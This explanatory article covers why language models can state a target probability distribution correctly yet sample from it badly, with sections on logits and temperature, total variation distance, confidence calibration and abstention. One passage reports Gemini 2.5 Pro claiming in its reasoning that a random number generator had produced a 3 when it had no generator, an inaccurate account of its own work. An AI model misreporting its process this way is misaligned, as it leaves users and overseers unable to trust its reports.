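# The gap between stating a probability distribution and sampling from it in language models

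## How a language model states a distribution and how it samples from one

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. People use language models for tasks that involve chance, such as picking a random number, standing in for survey respondents, or deciding where the right answer goes in a multiple-choice quiz. Each task has a target distribution, which is the set of possible outcomes and the probability each should have. Models can often state this distribution correctly and still produce outcomes that follow a very different one.

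In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a target distribution of 70% A and 30% B and asked for a single outcome. The model returned A in all 200 independent calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave probabilities of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

Each of the 200 answers is a draw. The share of draws that fall on each outcome is the sampling frequency, here 100% A and 0% B, and the probabilities in the written description are the stated distribution. A is a valid result of any single 70/30 draw, so the error shows only across many draws. The prompt contained the target probabilities, so the model had to do little more than repeat them to state the distribution, yet they do not determine how often it answers A.

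### From logits to a random pick

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's logit and *T* is the temperature, a setting outside the network. The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities. The denominator is the same for every token, so the natural logarithm of the odds between two tokens is the difference between their logits divided by *T*. Logit differences are measured in nats.

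A 70/30 split between A and B at temperature 1 needs a logit difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 nats. For the target in the opening case, Jang and colleagues measured 14.75 nats, or odds of about 2.5 million to one in favour of A. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest value the provider allows, halves the difference but still leaves odds of about 1,600 to one. Only a temperature near 17 would bring A and B to 70/30, but it would also spread probability over many other tokens.

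The network outputs probabilities, and separate software, the decoder, picks a token at random according to them. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as external to the model. In Gumbel-max sampling, one way to make the pick, the decoder adds a random number to each logit and takes the token with the highest total (*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). The draws are therefore random even if the network is fully deterministic. A model that answers at once can sample faithfully from a 70/30 target by putting probability 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, without generating any randomness itself.

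The decoder can also distort a good distribution. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so even a network with perfect 70/30 probabilities would return A in every call. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, discard the less probable tokens before sampling. When an answer runs over several tokens, the decoder picks one and appends it to the text, and the network then computes new logits for the next. The token that distinguishes one answer from another may therefore come after the first. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token.

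### Four ways to read a distribution from a model

Token probabilities give the most direct reading of the distribution a model samples from. If the answer is one token long and opens the reply, the decoder works from the untruncated probabilities of A and B at that position. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of several tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that a model answers a request for a random number with each integer from 1 to N. For each integer, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its successive tokens by the probability that the model stops there, then added the results for the two common spellings, with and without a leading space. Without the stopping probability, the event "the model wrote 1" would include part of the event "the model wrote 17", because 17 begins with a 1. Temperature also has to be applied at every token,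 not once to the probability of the whole answer.

This method has no sampling noise, though it leaves out a few odd spellings. To check it, Ansari took 5,000 draws from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The most likely number was 15, with a computed probability of 0.579 among valid answers and a share of 0.587 in the draws. The same calculation gives the chance that the model produces a bare valid number, which was only 15% in this test.

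Many current models write a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and token probabilities taken after it no longer describe the original choice. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, put the difference in symbols: such a reading gives p(x | reasoning), the probability of answer x given the reasoning already written, and not p(x). To recover p(x) one would have to average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

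$$p(x) = \sum_r p(r)\,p(x \mid r)$$

A model asked to pick A with 70% probability and B with 30% samples perfectly if its reasoning ends with "so I pick A" in 70% of calls and "so I pick B" in the other 30%. Yet the final token has a probability close to 1 in every call, because the reasoning already states the choice. Gu and colleagues therefore switched the reasoning off before reading any logits, and relied on actual draws for their main experiments.

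Independent draws test the whole system that a user interacts with, including its reasoning and decoder, and they work even when the provider keeps the model's logits private. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) split the error of such a test into sampling noise and the distance between the model's distribution and the target. With a fixed prompt and fixed settings, every call samples the same distribution, so this distance does not depend on the number of calls, n, while the sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The drawback is that the test needs many calls, especially to measure rare outcomes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests to Llama-3.3-70B, each for a single travel destination, produced two different places, while one request for a stated distribution produced 35.

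A one-reply list asks a model for many outcomes at once. Later items can depend on earlier ones, so the model can correct its proportions as it goes, but the list may not look random. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten lists of 20 outcomes on each of five targets. For a given target, every list had nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96, which independent draws could not produce. GPT-4o's fair-coin lists tended to alternate heads and tails. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits in one reply and found a pattern that repeated every ten digits.

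To get a stated distribution, a user asks the model for the probabilities in one call, often in a fixed format such as "A: 70%, B: 30%". The decoder still picks the tokens that spell out the percentages, but this does not draw an outcome from the stated distribution. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) stress in *Speak vs. Know* that nothing ties those percentages to the token probabilities that produce an actual answer. A user who needs outcomes can draw them from the stated percentages with an ordinary random number generator.

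Researchers prompt base models and instruction-tuned models differently. A base model is trained only to predict text and may not follow a bare instruction. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. Jang and colleagues showed base models three worked question-and-answer pairs before the test question, so that a failure to understand the request would not be counted as an inability to sample. To compare the two kinds of model, Ansari gave base models two examples and a final "A:" to complete, and required instruction-tuned models to begin their replies with "Answer: ", so that the number came in the same place for both. Instruction-tuned models usually sample worse than their base versions, though base models are far from perfect.

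### Measuring the distance to a target

The usual measure of error is the total variation distance, or TV: half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the opening case, the sampling frequencies are 1.00 and 0.00 and the target is 0.70 and 0.30, so the TV between them is half of 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.30. The stated distribution matches the target, so its TV is 0.

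A model that always gives the most probable outcome has a TV of 1 minus that outcome's target probability. Total collapse therefore gives a TV of 0.30 on a 70/30 target and 0.80 on a uniform choice among five options. TV alone does not show whether a model has collapsed, because a model that gave the more probable outcome 40% of the time on the 70/30 target would also score 0.30, even though its answers vary.

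Even a perfect sampler misses the target in any finite test. For a 70/30 target, the average error is roughly 0.37/√n, or about 0.07 with 30 draws and 0.026 with 200. This noise floor rises with the number of outcomes. For a uniform choice among five options, it is about 0.056 with 200 draws. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) subtracts the floor from the measured value and reports the remainder as "excess TV". This makes targets of different sizes easier to compare, but it slightly understates a complete collapse, because draws that never vary contain no noise to subtract. The 200 identical answers in the opening case would have an excess TV of about 0.274.

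Jang and colleagues scored GPT-4o's written probabilities by drawing 200 outcomes from them with a random number generator. For the uniform choice among five, the TV was 0.045. This is no higher than the floor, the TV that chance alone would produce, so it isn't evidence of an error in the written probabilities. On the same target, the lists the model wrote in a single reply had a TV of exactly 0.000 over 200 items. A perfect random sampler would match all five proportions exactly in only about one run in 28,000, so the lists were too accurate to be random.

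### Names and definitions of the gap

*Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Hopkins, Renda and Carbin, is an early study of sampling. They asked models, mostly base models from Meta's LLaMA family, for uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and for sentences from a small grammar with known probabilities. They distinguished independent completions of a fixed prompt from successive completions, each dependent on the ones before.

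Hopkins and colleagues found that independent readings generally came closer to the target than generated lists did, the reverse of what Jang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues later found. The conditions differed a good deal. Hopkins and colleagues put up to ten examples in the prompt, and they read the independent case from token probabilities at temperature 1 but generated the lists at 0.8 with truncation and a repetition penalty. They did not claim a general rule. Their error figures omit the factor of one half and are relative to a random baseline, so they are not directly comparable with later TV values. They also did not ask the models to state the distribution, so their tests cannot compare stating with sampling.

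*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the name "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Meister et al. measured the total variation distance (TV) from human groups' survey answers to two model outputs, a 30-item list and a stated distribution. The gap is the list's TV divided by the stated distribution's TV, minus 1. For GPT-4 the TVs were 0.278 and 0.229, a gap of 21%. In a footnote, they mention an alternative definition that uses token probabilities instead of the list. GPT-4's token probabilities had a TV of 0.550, so its gap under that definition would be 140%.

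Meister and colleagues count a list of draws written in one reply as sampling, while Jang and colleagues, who write of a "KNOWS/DOES split", count it as describing the distribution. Across five targets, GPT-4o's mean total variation distance (TV) from the target was 0.52 for separate draws, 0.03 for lists and 0.03 for written probabilities. Under Jang and colleagues' classification, the gap between describing and sampling is very large. Meister and colleagues' formula would compare the lists with the written probabilities and find almost no gap.

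A list is best treated separately from both stating a distribution and sampling from it, because its items can have the right proportions without being independent. Like sampling, a list yields usable outcomes, which a set of percentages does not, and people who generate synthetic data do ask for lists. But the repeated order is evidence against calling its items draws, and so is a test in which Jang and colleagues shortened the list. With one item per list, the total variation distance (TV) from the 70/30 target was 0.30, the same as for separate calls. With two items it fell to 0.06, so the improvement appears as soon as there is an earlier item to condition on.

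Studies also differ in how they test what a model "knows" about a distribution. Xiao and colleagues, who use the name "knowledge–sampling gap", tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could recognize if 100 given coin flips fitted a stated probability. Arabi and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could name the type of distribution and its parameters. It did so for at least 90% of targets in five of six families, but the probabilities it wrote out for each outcome were as far off as its draws. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses the plainer terms "verbalized" and "simulated" distributions.

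| Source | Name | "Knowing" side | "Doing" side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues | knowledge-to-simulation gap | stated distribution | one-reply list of 30 items |
| Xiao and colleagues | knowledge–sampling gap | judging whether given data fit a probability | independent draws |
| Gu and colleagues | knowing–doing gap | correct account of the target in the written reasoning | independent draws |
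| Jang and colleagues | KNOWS/DOES split | stated distribution or one-reply list | independent draws |
| Liu and colleagues | knowledge and behavior distributions | stated distribution | token probabilities |

In the narrowest useful sense, a model has a describe–sample gap when the distribution it states is closer to the target than its sampling frequencies are. This definition requires a target that somebody can specify or measure. A model that states and samples the same wrong distribution has no gap in this sense, however far both are from the target.

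## Why stated confidence and sampling frequency are different things

A model might write "I am 70% sure that the answer is A" about a quiz question, and "A: 70%, B: 30%" about a biased coin. Both statements give A a probability of 0.7, but researchers have to check them differently. They can check the quiz answer against an answer key, but a coin flip has no correct answer, so they have to measure how often the model outputs A over many calls.

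Confidence calibration compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Sampling fidelity compares the frequencies of a model's draws with a target distribution, so a request for a 70/30 draw should produce A in about 70% of calls. Self-report fidelity compares a model's description of its own outputs with those outputs. If it predicts that it would answer A in 70 of 100 calls, it should do so, whatever the target was. A related measure in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares a model's expressed confidence with its intrinsic confidence rather than its accuracy.

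The word "calibration" can be confusing here because it has more than one meaning. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use it for sampling fidelity and note that they do not mean calibrated uncertainty. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) similarly distinguishes stated probabilities that researchers check against how often each answer occurs in a body of text from those they check against whether an event happens.

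Each invented model below passes one comparison and fails the other two. Each model takes a factual quiz, responds to many separate requests for a 70/30 draw, and predicts how often it will return A.

| Invented model | Quiz | Share of A in its draws | Its prediction of that share | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% sure, 70% right | 100% | 70% | confidence calibration |
| Y | 95% sure, 60% right | 70% | 100% | sampling fidelity |
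| Z | 95% sure, 60% right | 100% | 100% | self-report fidelity |

GPT-4o's draws in the opening case looked like those of X and Z. Its written probabilities described the target in the prompt, so they do not belong in the prediction column. The model would have to be asked separately to predict its own answers.

### When the same answer every time is the best policy

Suppose that a factual question has two possible answers, and that the model's evidence makes A correct with probability 0.7. A model that always answers A is right 70% of the time. A model that answers A in 70% of calls and B in 30% is right only 58% of the time:

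$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$$

If the model answers A in a fraction *q* of calls, its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. These figures are averages over many such questions. On any single question, a model that always answers A is right in every call or in none.

Psychologists call the 70/30 policy probability matching, and people often follow it. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a test with these odds. A deck holds seven cards marked 1 and three marked 2. Participants predict the top card after each of ten shuffles and imagine earning $100 for every correct prediction. Predicting 1 every time earns $700 on average, while predicting seven 1s and three 2s earns $580, so the test's normative answer is ten 1s. Ten 1s would be a suspicious response to an instruction to simulate the ten shuffles,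 since a real deck would produce that result less than 3% of the time.

Most requests to a language model are ordinary tasks, in which any good reply will do. A user who wants a sentence translated doesn't mind if the model returns the same good translation in every call. In a randomized task, such as a request for a random six-digit number, the user cares about the distribution of replies. A model that always returned 482915 would fail at this task, but nobody could tell from one call.

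The two kinds of task also differ mathematically. Let *Q(x)* be the probability that a model gives reply *x*, and *u(x)* the value of that reply to the user. The model's score on an ordinary task is an average:

$$S(Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\,u(x)$$

On a factual question, a model's expected score is an average over its possible replies, so always giving one best reply achieves the highest possible score. On a randomized task, the score depends on the whole distribution of replies, *Q*. Total variation distance (TV), for example, reaches 0 only when *Q* equals the target. A model that states a 70% probability for A and answers A every time is behaving sensibly if the question was factual, but has failed if the user asked for a random draw.

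Some requests are ambiguous. A user who writes "Answer as a voter from this district would" may want the most likely answer or the answer of a randomly chosen voter. A model that always gives the majority answer has failed only if the user wanted a random choice.

Baldelli and colleagues argue that neither stage of ordinary training gives models an incentive to get their output probabilities right. The argument is stronger for the later stage, in which developers reward replies that succeed at a task or that people prefer. A reward that scores each reply separately has the form of *S(Q)* above, so a model can maximize it by always giving a single best reply. The earlier stage, next-token prediction, does reward a model for matching frequencies in text, but these may differ from the frequencies a user requests.

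### How researchers score confidence

After a graded quiz, each question *i* has a stated confidence *p* between 0 and 1 and a result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between them:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for an answer given with 70% confidence is 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. If a model gives answers with confidence *p* and a share *a* of them is right, its expected score is (*p* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). This is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *a*, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. At 70% accuracy, stating 70% confidence gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. The term *a*(1 − *a*) remains even when calibration is perfect, so the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone.

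Expected calibration error, or ECE, isolates the mismatch. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They told it to include only problems it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87. The model had solved 9 of these.

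| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The weighted average of the five differences is 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Part of this error probably arises because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

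The stated probabilities still helped predict which problems the model would solve. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. This figure is the AUROC, which measures ranking and is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model can rank problems well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every stated probability would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

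No similar mark for individual draws can make a sampler do best by choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%. Suppose a grader gave some number of points for each A and another number for each B. The average score would be a straight line in *q*, the share of A, so the best policy would be all A or all B, or every policy would tie if the points were equal. A tester has to collect many draws or read the token probabilities instead. One draw can reveal an error only if it is impossible under the target, such as a C.

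Measuring calibration also requires many answers, but each can come from a different question. Pooling single draws from different prompts can hide a sampling failure. If a tester took one draw from each of 100 different 70/30 prompts, a model that always answers A on 70 of them and always B on the other 30 would appear to sample perfectly.

### What tests of stated confidence have found

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and read the token probability of "True". *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that they found this probability fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. A value of 0.7 means that, at temperature 1, the model would reply "True" to the follow-up question in 70% of calls. It doesn't measure how often the model would produce the original answer.

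In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with human feedback could state confidence in text that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The wording of the request also affected calibration. Jhang reports that when GPT-4 listed four candidate answers with probabilities instead of a single answer, its ECE was lower on two question sets but higher on another.

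Later work has made these findings look much more dependent on the model and the prompt. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), a pre-registered study, tested seven small instruction-tuned models on 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the usable replies stated a confidence of 95 or more, though the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two of the models never stated a confidence below 50. Replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories did not help, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

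A stated confidence is generated text, and Cacioli ran the models at temperature 0, so the models may have put some probability on lower numbers that the decoder never picked. Cacioli also tested only small models with minimal prompts, and limits the claim to that combination.

A model's stated confidence can depend heavily on the form of its reply. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and one box has been ruled out. The model could not know which of the other two held the pencil. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. The researchers counted every score below 5 as uncertain, so four of the five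 possible scores were correct.

Larger models vary widely. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private four-option questions and asked 15 models each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, at 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated.

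Training can also make a model's stated confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones without producing good probabilities. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions, then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of the ten were correct. On new questions, the AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and it was right on 22.3% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77.1% of those where it stated 95%. The training targets depended on an answer key, so the model learned to predict its accuracy, not how often it would repeat an answer.

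### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its behavior or is only a number it writes on request. They used four-option factual questions and gave the model the option to abstain. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 questions without that option, and it got 63.7% right. They computed its confidence in each answer from the token probabilities after dividing the logits by 4.1, a value chosen to match confidence to accuracy on a separate set of questions.

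They then added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence from the earlier round predicted whether it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. That threshold was measured with a cautious prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

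To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. This evidence is a little less direct than it looks, because the researchers defined high confidence by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of the abstention option, and so their direction already included a tendency to abstain.

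In the last part of the experiment, GPT-4o was told to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. It responded to the threshold but applied it too strictly. When its measured confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models tested, beyond what the measure from token probabilities predicted. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence before being told that it could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 AUROC on average.

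Stated confidence seems to reflect partly how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran tested a simpler explanation, that models estimate correctness and then apply a cut-off, which would also make stated confidence predict abstention better than correctness. The test removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the token-based measure. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. Consistent with this, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence are nearly unrelated.

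If a model uses confidence as a threshold for answering, confidence helps decide which reply to give, as an ordinary task requires, and the model can then give that reply in every call. Kumaran and colleagues ran most of their main experiments at temperature 0, so their results show almost nothing about how often a model would change its answer to the same question.

### What calibration implies about sampling

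Two models can both be well calibrated and still sample answers at very different frequencies. Suppose one model always answers A on the earlier questions, where A is correct with probability 0.7, and states 70% confidence. Another answers A in 70% of calls, stating 70%, and B in the other 30%, stating 30%. Both have an ECE of 0, because each stated confidence matches the share of right answers. Their expected Brier scores are also both 0.21, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. The two models therefore score the same on both calibration measures, although their accuracies are 70% and 58%.

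Calibrated token probabilities are more informative, because for a one-token answer they determine the sampling frequencies at temperature 1, but only for the question being asked. A correction that works for factual confidence need not come close to fixing requested draws. Dividing GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 roughly calibrated it on factual questions. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 draw, they measured a logit difference of 14.75 nats. The same division would leave about 3.6 nats, and the model would still answer A in 97% of calls. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, far above 4.1, though the studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o.

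A model can also have intermediate accuracy across a set of questions even if the correctness of its answers to any one question varies very little. When Cacioli sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B, all ten were correct for 48.2% of the questions and none was correct for 36.5%. A stated confidence of 50% could be well calibrated across such a set even if the model almost never gave both right and wrong answers to the same question.

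Calibration affects sampling more directly when the prompt gives no target distribution and the model has to supply one. If a user asks for simulations of tomorrow's weather, the right frequency of rain depends on how likely rain is. A model with well-calibrated forecasts can state that chance, and the user can draw from it with a random number generator. If the model puts the chance at 95% when it is really 60%, even a perfect sampler will make it rain in 95% of the simulations.

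## Experiments in which the prompt gives the target probabilities

If a prompt states the target probabilities, a lack of information cannot explain why a model samples badly. Meister and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2024, before they turned to survey data. They gave a model the probability *p* that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip.

The token probability of "H" was far from *p*. The model came much closer when it wrote out the distribution or wrote a string of 30 flips in one reply. Rescaling the token probabilities with a temperature reduced their error, which suggests that they varied with *p* but were too extreme.

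### Recognizing which coin produced a set of flips

A model can pass the written part of the coin test by repeating a number from the prompt. Xiao and colleagues set a harder test of knowledge, in which Llama-3.1-70B had to judge data:

1. The researchers chose 11 coins whose probability of giving a 1 was 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A Python program made 100 independent flips of each coin.
2. They showed the model one set of flips and one of the 11 probabilities, and asked whether the flips came from a coin with that probability. Pairing every set with every probability gave an 11 by 11 grid of yes/no judgements. The right answer was "yes" in the 11 cells where the set and the probability matched and "no" in the other 110.
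3. They ran the test five times and averaged the model's accuracy in each cell.
4. They then asked the model itself for 100 flips of each coin, one per call, and put those flips through the same grid.

A model that always answered "no" would be right in 110 of the 121 cells, so the 11 matching cells are the most informative. With the computer's flips, Llama made only minor errors in those 11 cells and reliably rejected the wrong coins. Some error is unavoidable, because the number of ones in 100 flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 5.

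With the model's own flips, accuracy in the matching cells fell sharply for every coin except those with probabilities 0 and 1, whose outcomes are certain. Llama often classified its flips as coming from a coin with a higher probability of 1 than requested, which means it had produced too many ones.

Because Llama judged both sets of flips, the drop in accuracy suggests a problem with the flips rather than the judge. Xiao and colleagues also found support for this by counting flips directly. For each of 101 values of *p*, they collected 100 flips and compared the share of ones with *p*. Averaged over four wordings of the request, the difference was about 0.2 each for Llama, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B. A perfect sampler would miss by about 0.03 on average, and a model that always gave the more probable result would miss by about 0.25.

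### One answer for every target

Jang and colleagues moved from coins to targets with up to five outcomes. They made 200 separate calls to GPT-4o for each target, at temperature 1. The 70/30 case that opened the discussion of this gap was one of five:

| Target | Requested probabilities | Sampling frequencies (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Two digits | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.00 |
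| Three options | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Only the ends of a 1–5 scale | 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Five unequal options | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

For each of these targets, GPT-4o gave the same answer in at least 98% of calls. When asked to choose uniformly from 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. It matched only the target that required no variation, an instruction to output 5 every time.

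On the 1–5 scale, GPT-4o followed part of the instruction. The prompt asked for 1 and 5 equally often and ruled out 2, 3 and 4. The model never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it gave 1 in all 200 calls.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o was using the probabilities in the prompt. When the prompt contained no probabilities, the model answered A in all 200 calls, so its answers on the 70/30 target might have reflected a habit of choosing A. They swapped the numbers, giving A 30% and B 70%, and the model answered B in all 200 calls. The probabilities therefore determined which answer it gave, but it did not give the two answers in the stated proportions. The total variation distance (TV) from the target was 0.30 both before and after the swap.

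The comparison between sampling and describing used a slightly different set of five targets and ten prompts. Eight prompts asked for one outcome per call, either plainly or with correction or guidance. One asked for a list of 20 outcomes, and one asked for the probabilities. The table gives the TV for each target and, for reference, the score for always returning the same most probable outcome.

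| Target | Total collapse | Separate draws, range over eight prompts | One-reply lists | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, equally likely | 0.80 | 0.580–0.743 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.110–0.500 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.125–0.300 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.460–0.780 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.460–0.600 | 0.000 | 0.035 |

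The eight sampling prompts had average total variation distances (TVs) between 0.43 and 0.52 across the five targets, compared with 0.03 for lists and for stated distributions. The best sampling result, a TV of 0.110 on the fair coin, was more than twice the TV of the worst description. Some sets of draws were further from the target than if the model had always chosen the most probable outcome, because it settled on less probable ones.

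Jang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. With the plain sampling prompt, the TV exceeded 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target. With lists, it never exceeded 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly what total collapse would produce on four of the five targets. GPT-5.4 varied its answers more, and its average TV was about 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o.

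This replication compared draws only with lists, so the direct comparison between draws and written probabilities on these targets comes from GPT-4o alone. It would be surprising if GPT-5.4 could not write down a distribution it had just read, but the replication didn't test this.

### Correct reasoning followed by a biased choice

Researchers can also look for knowledge of the target in models that reason in writing before they answer. Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro on three targets: a digit from 0 to 9, any number between 0 and 1, and a draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They collected 1,024 independent draws for each target.

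They then ran goodness-of-fit tests, each of which gives a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much as the model did. The largest of the 12 p-values was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², so chance cannot explain the errors. With this many draws, even a moderate bias produces a tiny p-value, so the p-values don't measure how large the errors were. The frequencies show that the biases were large, with the models strongly favouring particular digits, such as 7, and the middle of continuous ranges.

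The order of the options also affected which ones a model favoured. It favoured "up" when the set was "left, right, up, down, fire", but "left" and "right" when the set was "up, down, left, right, fire".

The models often described the target correctly in their written reasoning. In one example, according to a summary of its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each digit a probability of one in ten, picked 7, and described the choice as random enough. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave the right probabilities, then reported that a random number generator had produced a 3, although it had no generator to call in this test. Its final answer was 8. Gu and colleagues present these as illustrations and don't report how often the reasoning was correct, so they measured the models' knowledge of the target less exactly than their sampling.

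They also built a task in which biased sampling has a cost. An agent guards four servers, A to D, and inspects one on each request. An attacker who knows how often the agent inspects each server attacks one of them, and succeeds unless the agent happens to inspect it at that moment. The attacker's best choice is the server that the agent inspects least, which gives a success rate of

$$1 - \min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)$$

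where each *p* is the share of inspections that a server receives. The least-inspected of four servers can receive at most a quarter of the inspections, so the agent can do no better than inspect all four equally often. This holds the attacker to a success rate of 75%.

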